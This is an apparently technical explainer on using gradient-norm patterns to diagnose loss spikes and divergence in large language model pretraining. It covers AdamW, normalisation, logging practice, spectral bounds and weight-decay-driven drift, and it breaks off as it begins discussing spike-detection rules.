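# Gradient-norm signatures as diagnostics of training divergence in large language models

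## Gradients, loss spikes and divergence in language-model training

The gradient norm measures how steeply a neural network's training loss changes as its parameters change. Nearly every team that pretrains a large language model records it at each training step, alongside the loss. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a corpus that may contain trillions of words. Some pretraining runs become unstable. The loss jumps or climbs, and the gradient norm usually jumps too. If the loss never comes back down, the run has diverged, and the team has to work out why.

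### Loss, gradient and gradient norm

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these scores output logits. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

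In exact arithmetic, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponential magnifies gaps between scores, so a token that scores 10 above another gets about 22,000 times its probability.

The loss at one position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average over all positions in a batch of text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that spread its probability evenly over 200,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.2 nats per token. At a training loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 14%.

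The gradient $g$ is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves a little. The gradient norm compresses the list into one number, the square root of the sum of squares over all $N$ parameters:

$$\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i^2}$$

Most training recipes then apply gradient clipping, which caps the norm at a threshold $c$, commonly 1.0. In the form that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *AdaGC*, the rule is

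$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

If the gradient norm is 5 and the clipping threshold $c$ is 1, clipping shrinks every entry to a fifth of its size and leaves the direction unchanged. The norm is worth recording before clipping, because afterwards it can't exceed $c$, however large the original gradient was.

### One training step with AdamW

Plain gradient descent would subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. Language-model training more often uses AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* as a correction to an earlier optimizer, Adam. For each parameter AdamW keeps two running averages, one of the gradient (the first moment, $m$) and one of its square (the second moment, $v$):

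$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and so begin too small. AdamW corrects for this with $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and then moves the parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1} \right)$$

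Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter towards zero.

Because AdamW divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, the gradient norm does not measure the size of the step. If every gradient in a run were a thousand times larger, the numerator and denominator would grow together and AdamW would take almost exactly the same steps. A sudden change in the gradients, however, can change the step size. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and then jumps to 10. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the default in Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, the second moment barely changes and the parameter's update grows by about 81%. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common choice for language models, the second moment rises enough that the update shrinks by about 22%.

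The constant $\epsilon$ can decide whether a run works. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters at a very high learning rate and found that typical gradient entries had shrunk to about $10^{-8}$, the default value of $\epsilon$. When gradients are this small, $\epsilon$ makes up much of the denominator and the updates become too small. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss, and raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the run diverge.

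Weight decay has two conventions, and a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. In the formula above, the learning rate multiplies the decay term, as it does by default in PyTorch, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value for language models. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, the decay term is scaled by the schedule but not by the peak learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues use $10^{-4}$ with the original version and 0.1 with PyTorch's default.

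The learning rate follows a schedule. It starts near zero and rises over a few thousand steps, a phase called warmup, then usually either falls slowly or stays flat. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) use 2,000 warmup steps and then decay the rate to a tenth of its peak. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The largest was trained with 4,500 warmup steps, after which the rate stayed at its peak. Wortsman and colleagues found that longer warmup made the final loss less sensitive to the choice of learning rate, most clearly in their larger models.

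### Where trouble starts in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token's representation, a vector $x$, through a stack of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the passage through layer $\ell$ as

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and nothing in the formula stops this sum from growing.

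Normalisation layers keep the growth from reaching the computations inside each layer. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector of $d$ entries by its own root mean square, with a small $\epsilon$ of its own:

$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Models usually multiply the result by a learned gain. The division also scales gradients on the backward pass, making them smaller when the incoming vector is larger. A growing residual stream can therefore lower the gradient norm, which is one reason a low norm doesn't prove that training is healthy.

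Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each token $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all vectors. The match between a query and a key gives an attention logit, a softmax over the logits gives weights $a_{ij}$, and the output is a weighted sum of values:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{z_{i\ell}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

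with $d_h$ the length of the query and key vectors. Because the logit is a product, doubling both queries and keys quadruples it. Once the logits are large, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a single token and learning through that layer degrades. Many recent models normalise queries and keys first (QK-norm) to rule this out.

The final layer multiplies the last, normalised state of the residual stream by a large matrix to give the output logits. These logits can also drift to extreme values, so some training recipes add the z-loss, a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, to keep them near zero.

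Mixture-of-experts models have one more weak point. They replace the feed-forward part of a layer, a small network that processes each token separately, with many parallel copies called experts, and use only a few for any one token. A router gives each expert $e$ a score $r_e$, keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ highest, and mixes their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{e \in S} p_e\, \mathrm{FFN}_e(x), \qquad p_e = \frac{e^{r_e}}{\sum_{e' \in S} e^{r_{e'}}}$$

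Zhang and colleagues use 16 experts and route each token to two of them. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 experts per layer and routes each token to eight, plus one that every token uses. If the router sends most tokens to the same few experts, the others stop learning, a failure known as router collapse.

### Three kinds of failure

A fast spike is a sudden rise in the loss that recovers, and one standard explanation is overshooting. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $s$, the loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}s\theta^2$, and gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $(1-\eta s)$ at every step. If $\eta s$ exceeds 2, each step lands further from the bottom than the last, on alternating sides. In a real network the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The run often lands in a flatter region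 and continues training, which is why the loss recovers. In a small transformer, Farid found several eigenvalues 5% to 14% above the limit of $2/\eta$, and concludes that crossing it does not by itself signal divergence.

Some spikes do lasting harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last a few steps and barely affect the model, while wide spikes can push benchmark results close to random guessing. The K2 Team made the same distinction in *K2-V2* (2025), a report on the predecessor of K2-Horizon, and rolled training back automatically only for wide spikes.

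In a slow divergence, the loss climbs and stays up. Zhang and colleagues count a run as diverged if its loss exceeds its lowest value so far by more than 0.5 nats per token for at least 600 consecutive steps. A rise of 0.5 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 39%, so this threshold excludes ordinary noise, while the 600-step minimum excludes spikes that recover. They illustrate the need for both conditions with four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same noisy data, identical except for the random seed. Two diverged, and a third spiked and recovered, which they count as stable. Because the outcome can depend on the seed, they repeat every experiment with 20 seeds and report the share of runs that diverge.

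The definition suits experiments that run to the end but works poorly in production. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, 600 steps cover about 156 million tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model consumed about 34 million tokens per step, so 600 steps would be about 20 billion tokens, and no team would wait that long. In one K2-Horizon episode, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still elevated 433 steps later, when the team rolled back and ended that branch of the run. Under the 600-step rule this is not a divergence, though nobody knows whether it would have become one.

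Zaiqian Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, call the late failure, which appears only after long healthy training, a time-bomb spike. They trained models of 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the compute-optimal amount. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher rate stopped falling and rose steadily until the end.

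Junlin Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, describe a subtler failure in a 450-million-parameter model trained with FlashAttention-3, a fast implementation of attention that works largely in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Training went well for 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold and the loss drifted up, finishing 0.2 nats above that of an otherwise identical run that computed attention in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32. No calculation overflowed or returned an invalid number. The final gap was also below the 0.5 nats in Zhang and colleagues' definition, so a monitor built on that rule could have missed the failure. Short test runs also offer little protection against late failures, which appear only after the team has used much of its compute.

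### Why the cause matters

Recovering from a bad spike takes a lot of time and compute. Teams usually resume from a saved checkpoint, either the latest one (a restart, in K2-Horizon's terms) or an earlier one (a rollback). The K2 Team rolled its largest model back 40 times, and the deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or over 140 billion tokens of training. *ZClip* (2025) relays a report that loss spikes added 30 days and 129.3 megawatt-hours to the training of one 65-billion-parameter model, and notes that PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, had to be rewound after each of more than 20 spikes.

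Different causes also call for different repairs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two early spikes to stretches of data with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated across the whole context. In that case, the data needs fixing. For spikes caused by a slow second moment, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that lowering $\beta_2$ made them rarer in a 187-million-parameter model. Sometimes the right response is to wait. In *COPUS* (2026), the loss spiked when the batch size, and with it the learning rate, went up, but it settled within a few steps once the second moment had caught up. The wrong repair can seem to work for a while. When Zaiqian Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that set off fast spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, they only delayed the next spikes.

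A successful restart does not reveal the cause of a loss spike. Wang and colleagues resumed a run with the same data and the same seed, and the spike did not return. The backward pass of FlashAttention is not exactly repeatable, and the tiny numerical differences were enough to prevent the spike.

The main difficulty is that many causes produce the same symptom, a large gradient. Wang and colleagues triggered spikes by raising $\beta_2$, lowering $\epsilon$ and computing RMSNorm at lower precision, and in such settings the gradient norm jumped with the loss. They conclude that there is no need to look for the cause. Their method clips the gradient of each parameter tensor (such as a weight matrix) against that tensor's recent average, and it reduced their measure of spikes to zero on three models of up to about 10 billion parameters.

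This is a fair challenge to the need for diagnosis, and clipping may well be enough for occasional outlier gradients. It helps less when the gradient is wrong and not just large, because it shortens a tensor's gradient without correcting its direction. In the FlashAttention-3 case, a repair to the forward computation stopped the thousandfold growth and the run stayed stable, but the errors in the affected layers' query gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves.

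The gradient norm also combines the gradients of every parameter in the model, so it can understate a local fault. If the total norm is 1.0 and one layer's gradient norm grows fivefold from 0.1, the total rises only to about 1.11, because the norms add in squares. The FlashAttention-3 fault was in two of 24 layers. Telling causes apart therefore requires a signature, a pattern across several recorded quantities that is more likely under one cause than under the others. For example, a jump in the gradient norm suggests a different kind of fault when attention logits are in the thousands than when they are ordinary and the output logits are drifting.

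## Recording the gradient norm and knowing its normal course

A team can recognise a signature only in quantities it recorded during the run. The first quantity to record is the global gradient norm at every step, before clipping. Normal values differ between models. A norm of 3 is routine for some small models but rare for the largest K2-Horizon model, so anyone reading the log also needs to know what determines the norm's size and how it drifts in a healthy run.

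### What to log

| Quantity | How to compute it | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Global gradient norm | Root of the sum of squares over all parameters, before clipping, at every step | First alarm |
| Gradient norm per layer and parameter type | The same sum over one group, such as the query matrix of layer 12 | Locates a fault that the global norm dilutes |
| Clipped share | Fraction of recent steps with a norm above the threshold | Separates occasional clipping from permanent rescaling |
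| Parameter norm | Root of the sum of squared weights, per group | Accounts for much of the gradient's slow drift |
| Update norm | Norm of the change that the optimizer makes to each group | Measures the actual step, which under AdamW the gradient norm does not |

Recording the group norms adds almost no overhead. The training code already has to sum squares tensor by tensor, so it only needs to save the partial sums before adding them up.

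Logging the gradient norm after clipping discards the most useful part of the record, the size of the norms above the threshold. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, Kirouane (2026) logged the loss and the pre-clipping norm at each of the 366,211 updates in 32 training runs of small Greek-English models. After warmup, between 98.7% and 99.99% of the norms exceeded the clipping threshold of 1. Typical values lay between 2.6 and 3.6, and the largest was 384.6. A post-clipping log of these runs would be nearly flat at 1.0, and a norm of 384.6 would look the same as a norm of 2.

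Averaging can also hide short spikes. According to *K2-Horizon*, half of the loss spikes in the first training phase of the largest model's final trajectory lasted four steps or fewer. Suppose the gradient norm sits at 0.2 and jumps to 10 for four steps. Its average over 2,000 steps rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, and the median and 95th percentile don't change. The K2 Team plots the norm as a median and a percentile band over 2,000-step bins, which is fine for showing drift but can't show a single short event. Kirouane plots the loss as an average but the gradient norm as the maximum within each bin, so its spikes stay visible. Thinning the log is worse than thinning the plot. If the code records only every tenth step, a four-step event goes unrecorded six times out of ten.

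### Summing the norm across devices

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the training code has to assemble the norm from pieces. In the setup that *K2-Horizon* describes, each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the parameters and of the gradient. The GPUs first compute gradients on different parts of the batch. They then combine these gradients and leave each GPU with the finished values for its own slice, an operation called a reduce-scatter. The K2 Team runs this step in FP32, although the model itself computes in BF16. Each GPU $r$ can then square and sum its own entries, and the GPUs exchange one number each:

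$$\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_r s_r}, \qquad s_r = \sum_{i \in \text{slice } r} g_i^2$$

If several GPUs hold copies of the same parameter, the sum should count it once.

An easy mistake is to average the GPUs' local norms. If 64 slices each have a norm of 0.1, the global norm is 0.8, but the average is 0.1. The error matters more during a spike. If one slice's norm jumps from 0.1 to 5, the global norm jumps from 0.8 to about 5.1, but the average rises only from 0.10 to 0.18.

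Taking norms before the GPUs have combined their gradients causes a different problem, because the log would then mostly measure noise. Each GPU's gradient is a common signal plus noise from the text it processed. If the signal has norm 0.3 and the noise has norm 4, a single GPU's norm is about 4.0. Averaging the gradients of 256 GPUs shrinks the noise by a factor of 16, to 0.25, and the norm of the result is about 0.39.

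By the same arithmetic, the norm depends on batch size. Kirouane used 8,192 tokens per update and suggests that this small batch contributed to the high norms. The largest K2-Horizon model used 4,096 times as many tokens per update, which would make the noise 64 times smaller if everything else were equal. The gradient norm should therefore fall when a team enlarges the batch mid-run.

### From norm to RMS

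The gradient norm grows with the number of parameters even if the typical entry stays the same. Dividing by the square root of that number gives the root mean square (RMS), the size of a typical entry:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(g) = \frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a gradient norm of 0.5, the square root of $N$ is about 83,700 and the RMS is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. In a model with 120 million parameters, the same norm gives an RMS of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

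This makes the usual clipping threshold look rather arbitrary. All six models in *K2-Horizon* clip at 1.0, though they range from about 1.1 billion to 379 billion total parameters. When the gradient norm equals 1.0, the typical gradient entry is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in the smallest model and $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ in the largest, a nineteenfold difference. The threshold is a convention that works well enough, and crossing it is not evidence of a fault.

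Both the norm and the RMS are worth recording for each parameter group. The norm shows how much a group contributes to the global total, while the RMS can be compared across groups of different sizes and with Adam's $\epsilon$. A square matrix of width 4,096 with a gradient norm of 0.05 has an RMS of $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. A normalisation gain with 4,096 entries and the same norm has an RMS of $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 64 times larger.

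### What sets the norm's size

Backpropagation computes the gradient from the loss backwards. At each layer it multiplies the incoming gradient by the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. If $x_1$ is the input to the first of $N$ layers and $y_N$ is the output of the last, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_N}\, J_N J_{N-1} \cdots J_1$$

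A long product is sensitive to small changes in its factors. If each of 64 layers increases the gradient norm by 5%, the norm grows by a factor of about 23 across all the layers. At 10% per layer, it grows by a factor of about 450.

Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, use this product to derive an upper limit on the gradient. They split each layer into its attention step and its feed-forward step, each of which adds something to the residual stream:

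$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad y = x' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which is like RMSNorm but also subtracts the mean. The paper calls the attention and feed-forward parts sub-layers, and the terms $x$ and $x'$ the shortcut, because they pass through unchanged.

The derivation needs the spectral norm of a matrix, written $\|\cdot\|_2$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and the same holds for sums. The Jacobian of the feed-forward step, $J_{\mathrm{FF}}$, is the identity plus a second matrix, and the identity has spectral norm 1. With $W_1$ and $W_2$ as the two feed-forward matrices and $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ as the Jacobian of the normalisation layer, and with the activation function left out for simplicity, this gives

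$$\|J_{\mathrm{FF}}\|_2 \le 1 + \|W_1\|_2\, \|W_2\|_2\, \|J_{\mathrm{LN}}\|_2$$

For matrices of random Gaussian entries with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the spectral norms are approximately $\sigma_1(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ff}}})$ and $\sigma_2(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ff}}})$, where $d$ is the model's width and $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ the inner width of the feed-forward part. The normalisation layer contributes $1/\sigma_{x'}$, where $\sigma_{x'}$ is the standard deviation of the shortcut's entries. Putting these together:

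$$\|J_{\mathrm{FF}}\|_2 \le 1 + \left(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ff}}}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma_1 \sigma_2}{\sigma_{x'}}$$

The attention step, with Jacobian $J_{\mathrm{Attn}}$, has a limit of the same form,

$$\|J_{\mathrm{Attn}}\|_2 \le 1 + 2\sqrt{d}\, \|J^Z\|_2\, \frac{\sigma_O}{\sigma_x}$$

with $\sigma_O$ the standard deviation of attention's output matrix and $J^Z$ the Jacobian of everything in attention before that matrix. Multiplying these limits over all layers bounds the whole gradient.

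Both fractions are small if the sub-layer weights in the numerator are small and the shortcut in the denominator is large, which are the two conditions in Takase and colleagues. The standard initialisation meets the first condition because it draws weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$ and shrinks $W_2$ and the attention output matrix further by a factor of $\sqrt{1/(2N)}$. It does not meet the second because it draws the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, with the same standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$.

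For example, in a model with width 4,096, an inner width four times as large and 32 layers, the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ff}}})^2$ is 0.45. With embeddings at the default scale, $\sigma_{x'}$ is about 0.01 near the bottom of the model, and the limit for one feed-forward step is about 46. With embeddings of standard deviation 1, the limit falls to 1.45. The default embeddings also shrink as the model gets wider, so the limit for the early layers rises with width.

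### Why normalisation divides the gradient

The factor $1/\sigma_{x'}$ follows from what a normalisation layer does. Write $r$ for the RMS of the input $x$, and leave out the learned gain and the small constant $\epsilon$. RMSNorm returns $x/r$, and its Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial (x/r)}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{d\, r^2}\right)$$

The output depends only on the direction of $x$. If $x$ is ten times longer, the same small change turns it by a tenth of the angle, so the gradient is a tenth as large. The bracketed term removes the part of the gradient that points along $x$, because moving along $x$ only changes its length. In a wide model, this is only one of several thousand directions, so the layer mostly just divides the gradient by $r$.

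### The experiments behind the bound

Takase and colleagues tested their conditions using GPT-style models and English web text. One remedy multiplied the embeddings by $\sqrt{d}$, as the original 2017 transformer did but later implementations did not. The results below include perplexity on the WikiText benchmark (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

| Model size | Learning rate | Default embeddings | Scaled embeddings |
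|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | Spikes; 30.03 | No spikes; 29.86 |
| 1.7 billion | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | More frequent spikes; 22.58 | No spikes; 21.29 |
| 13 billion | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | Loss rose from about step 10,000 and the run failed | 14.47 |
| 13 billion | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15.12 | 15.25 |

Normalising the embeddings worked as well as scaling them at the two smaller sizes. A third method, which shrinks the gradient that reaches the embeddings but leaves their scale alone, did not stop the spikes. This suggests that the size of the shortcut matters and that shrinking one layer's gradient is not enough.

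The experiments support the remedy better than they support the explanation for the spikes. Takase and colleagues noticed that sudden gradient growth accompanied loss spikes in preliminary runs, and assumed that the growth caused them. But rescaling the embeddings also changes the forward computation, so it could prevent spikes in some other way. The limit also applies to the gradient at the first layer's input, which feeds into the parameter gradients but is not the gradient norm that teams log. And a high limit allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. The 13-billion-parameter model with default embeddings trained without trouble at the lower learning rate. At the higher rate it went wrong only after about 10,000 steps, when its weights were no longer the random matrices that the derivation assumes.

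If gradient norms are high in the earliest layers from the start of a run, the scale of the embeddings is worth checking. The paper recommends combining its conditions with other stabilising methods.

### When a small norm is the symptom

Dividing by the input's RMS can also make gradients too small. The last normalisation layer divides the gradient by the RMS of the residual stream before passing it to any transformer layer. Wortsman and colleagues found that the RMS of the layers' outputs rose with the learning rate and with depth. They also found that the gradient RMS of the first feed-forward matrix in the first layer, averaged over the last 500 steps, fell as models grew and as the learning rate rose. They saw similar trends elsewhere in the model.

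The trend led them to their 4.8-billion-parameter runs at a learning rate of 0.3, in which a smaller $\epsilon$ improved the loss and a larger one caused divergence. For a parameter with a steady gradient of size $g$, AdamW's step before the learning rate and weight decay is

$$\frac{g}{g + \epsilon}$$

If $g$ is $10^{-8}$, the step is half its full size with the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, almost full size with $\epsilon = 10^{-15}$, and 1% of full size with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. Weight decay does not shrink with the step. Wortsman and colleagues warn that a layer may collapse if its gradients become this small while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay stay the same. In their run, the smaller $\epsilon$ also reduced the collapse of the gradient itself.

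A learning rate of 0.3 is extreme, since the largest K2-Horizon model's learning rate peaked at $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, some 2,000 times lower. The typical gradient entry in the 7-billion-parameter example above is also about 600 times larger than the default $\epsilon$, so this failure is probably uncommon in current runs. But the global norm would be a poor guide to it, because a few groups with large gradients can keep the norm high while another group's gradients shrink towards $\epsilon$. If the entire gradient of a 4.8-billion-parameter model had an RMS of $10^{-8}$, its norm would be about 0.0007, which would be easy to notice, but a single layer at that level could go unnoticed for a long time.

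When a parameter group's gradient shrinks, its update norm divided by the learning rate should stay level, because AdamW compensates for the smaller gradient. If this ratio falls along with the gradient, $\epsilon$ has come to dominate the denominator of AdamW's update.

### Slow drift in healthy runs

The gradient norm also changes over hundreds of thousands of steps even when nothing is wrong. Most commonly, it rises towards the end of training while the loss continues to fall. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found this rise with every optimizer it compared, although the level of the norm differed between them. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found it for most optimizers with cosine or linear learning-rate decay. The norm stayed flatter when the learning rate was constant until a cooldown over the last 20% of training.

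Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains the rise through weight decay. Take a weight matrix whose output goes straight into a normalisation layer, and write $x$ for its weights. Doubling $x$ doubles the output, and the normalisation layer undoes the doubling, so the loss does not depend on the length of $x$. The gradient $g$ is therefore at right angles to $x$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, Pythagoras's theorem gives the new length:

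$$\|x_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 \|x_t\|^2 + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2$$

Weight decay shortens the weights and each gradient step lengthens them. After many steps the two effects balance. Setting the old and new lengths equal, and dropping a tiny term in $\lambda^2$, leaves

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|x\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

The learning rate is in the denominator, so as the schedule lowers it, the balance moves towards larger gradients and smaller weights. For AdamW, Defazio gets the same right-hand side, but the norms weight each entry by Adam's denominator. This version is more approximate because it leaves out momentum and treats the second moment as nearly constant.

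*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) states the link to weight size more directly. If the loss ignores the scale of a matrix $W$, then for any positive $c$

$$\nabla L(cW) = \frac{1}{c}\, \nabla L(W)$$

so halving the weights doubles the gradient. Under AdamW the weights settle at a length roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which makes the gradient norm of these matrices roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda/\eta}$. In a model of 1.2 billion parameters, the norms of the query, key and value matrices rose during warmup and shrank as the learning rate fell, and their gradient norms grew late in training as the weights shrank.

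The paper also compared two runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay, the first with $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ and the second with $\eta = 0.004$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Their loss curves nearly coincided, but in the layer the paper shows, the norms of the query and key matrices were about twice as large in the second run. By the scaling rule, the gradients of those matrices should be about half as large in that run. Two runs that train equally well can therefore have quite different gradient norms, so a reference value from another team's recipe is of little use.

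The same theory predicts how far the weights should move. At balance, one AdamW step changes a matrix by a fraction of its own length equal to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\eta\lambda(1-\beta_1)}{1+\beta_1}}$$

if successive gradients behave like independent noise. With the learning rate, weight decay and $\beta_1$ of the largest K2-Horizon model, this comes to about 0.1% per step. A team that logs update and parameter norms can check its own ratio against the formula, though real gradients are not pure noise and only a rough match is reasonable.

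### Testing the weight-decay explanation

If weight decay causes the late rise, then changing the weight decay should remove it. Defazio scales $\lambda$ by the current learning rate divided by its peak, which makes the balance point constant:

$$\hat\lambda_t = \lambda\, \frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}, \qquad \frac{\|g\|}{\|x\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta_{\max}}}$$

With AdamW, the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter model more than doubled towards the end of a run on 200 billion tokens. AdamC, a corrected version of AdamW, removed most of the rise, kept the weight norms far more stable and reached a lower loss. The rise does not appear in runs of 10 billion tokens, a common length for testing optimizers.

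This is good evidence because the intervention acts on the proposed cause, but it does not cover every kind of drift. In an image classifier that Defazio also trained, the correction removed the sharp rise at the end but left a slow upward trend through the whole run. The derivation applies to matrices that feed directly into a normalisation layer, and transformer matrices don't always do so. The correction in the language model treats every matrix except the output layer as if it did, which goes beyond what the derivation covers.

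The gradient norm can also rise for reasons other than a falling learning rate. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which studies a method without a conventional learning-rate schedule, the gradient norm more than doubled during training with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier with 0.002. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* also reports a large increase late in training with a weight decay of 0.5.

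The normal course of the gradient norm also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a newer optimizer, normalises the update for a whole matrix, and its updates are not at right angles to the weights. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that Defazio's argument does not apply to Muon, and derives the same correction in another way. Some teams already train with corrected weight decay. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how to tune AdamC through the relative step size and the steady-state parameter norm. A large late rise in the gradient norm during such a run would need another explanation.

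### K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

The gradient norm of the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 did not follow the usual course. According to *K2-V2*, it started low, rose gradually, peaked about halfway through training and then declined, though it stayed above its initial level. The parameter norm peaked near step 200,000 of 1.25 million and then fell gradually. Both norms were therefore falling in the second half of the run, whereas under the scaling rule the gradient should grow as the weights shrink. The K2 Team calls the decline non-standard and does not explain it.

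Part of the answer may be that the weights had too little time to follow the schedule. Weight decay acts over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is about 133,000 steps at K2-V2's peak learning rate and weight decay. The whole run was about nine times that long. Defazio's runs of the 120-million-parameter model were between about 40 and 770 times as long as the corresponding period, depending on the learning rate. A slow response could explain a weak late rise but not a fall, so something else must have been reducing K2-V2's gradients. K2-V2 still trained successfully, and a slow decline in the gradient norm is not by itself a reason to intervene.

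*K2-Horizon* reports that the gradient norm of its largest model exceeded the clipping threshold on about 1.5% of steps in the first training phase and 0.5% in the second, which used an updated data mix. These figures include steps that the team later discarded. Clipping was this rare even though the run had 40 rollbacks and was among the less stable in its model family.

Kirouane's 32 runs clipped the gradient at nearly every step, and all finished without an infinite or invalid loss or gradient. AdamW largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient, so clipping at every step need not harm training. The share of steps clipped is therefore most useful when compared with earlier values from the same run. A rise from 1% to 20% within a few thousand steps deserves attention, while a steady 99% mostly reflects a threshold that is low for the batch size.

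The scaling rule gives a rough limit on how much of a late rise in gradient norm weight decay can explain. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the gradient norm of the affected matrices should grow by a factor of at most about 3.2, and if it falls to a hundredth, by at most 10. Growth from weight decay should also be gradual, appear in most layers and come with shrinking weight norms. The thousandfold growth in the FlashAttention-3 run was far outside that range and came from two layers.

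## Detecting a spike and judging how much warning the gradient norm gives

A spike may last only one step, while drift takes thousands. Detection rules tell them apart by comparing each new value with a baseline. They differ in how they compute the baseline and how far above it a value must rise to count as a spike.

### Detection rules

The simplest baseline detector is a fixed threshold on the gradient norm. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that skipped five optimizer steps whenever the norm before clipping exceeded 5, which happened twice, at norms of 5.78 and 6.88. A fixed threshold is easy to audit, but someone has to choose it for each run, and it becomes outdated as the norm drifts. If the usual norm has fallen to 0.2, a jump to 0.9 is large, but it triggers neither a threshold of 5 nor ordinary clipping at 1.0.

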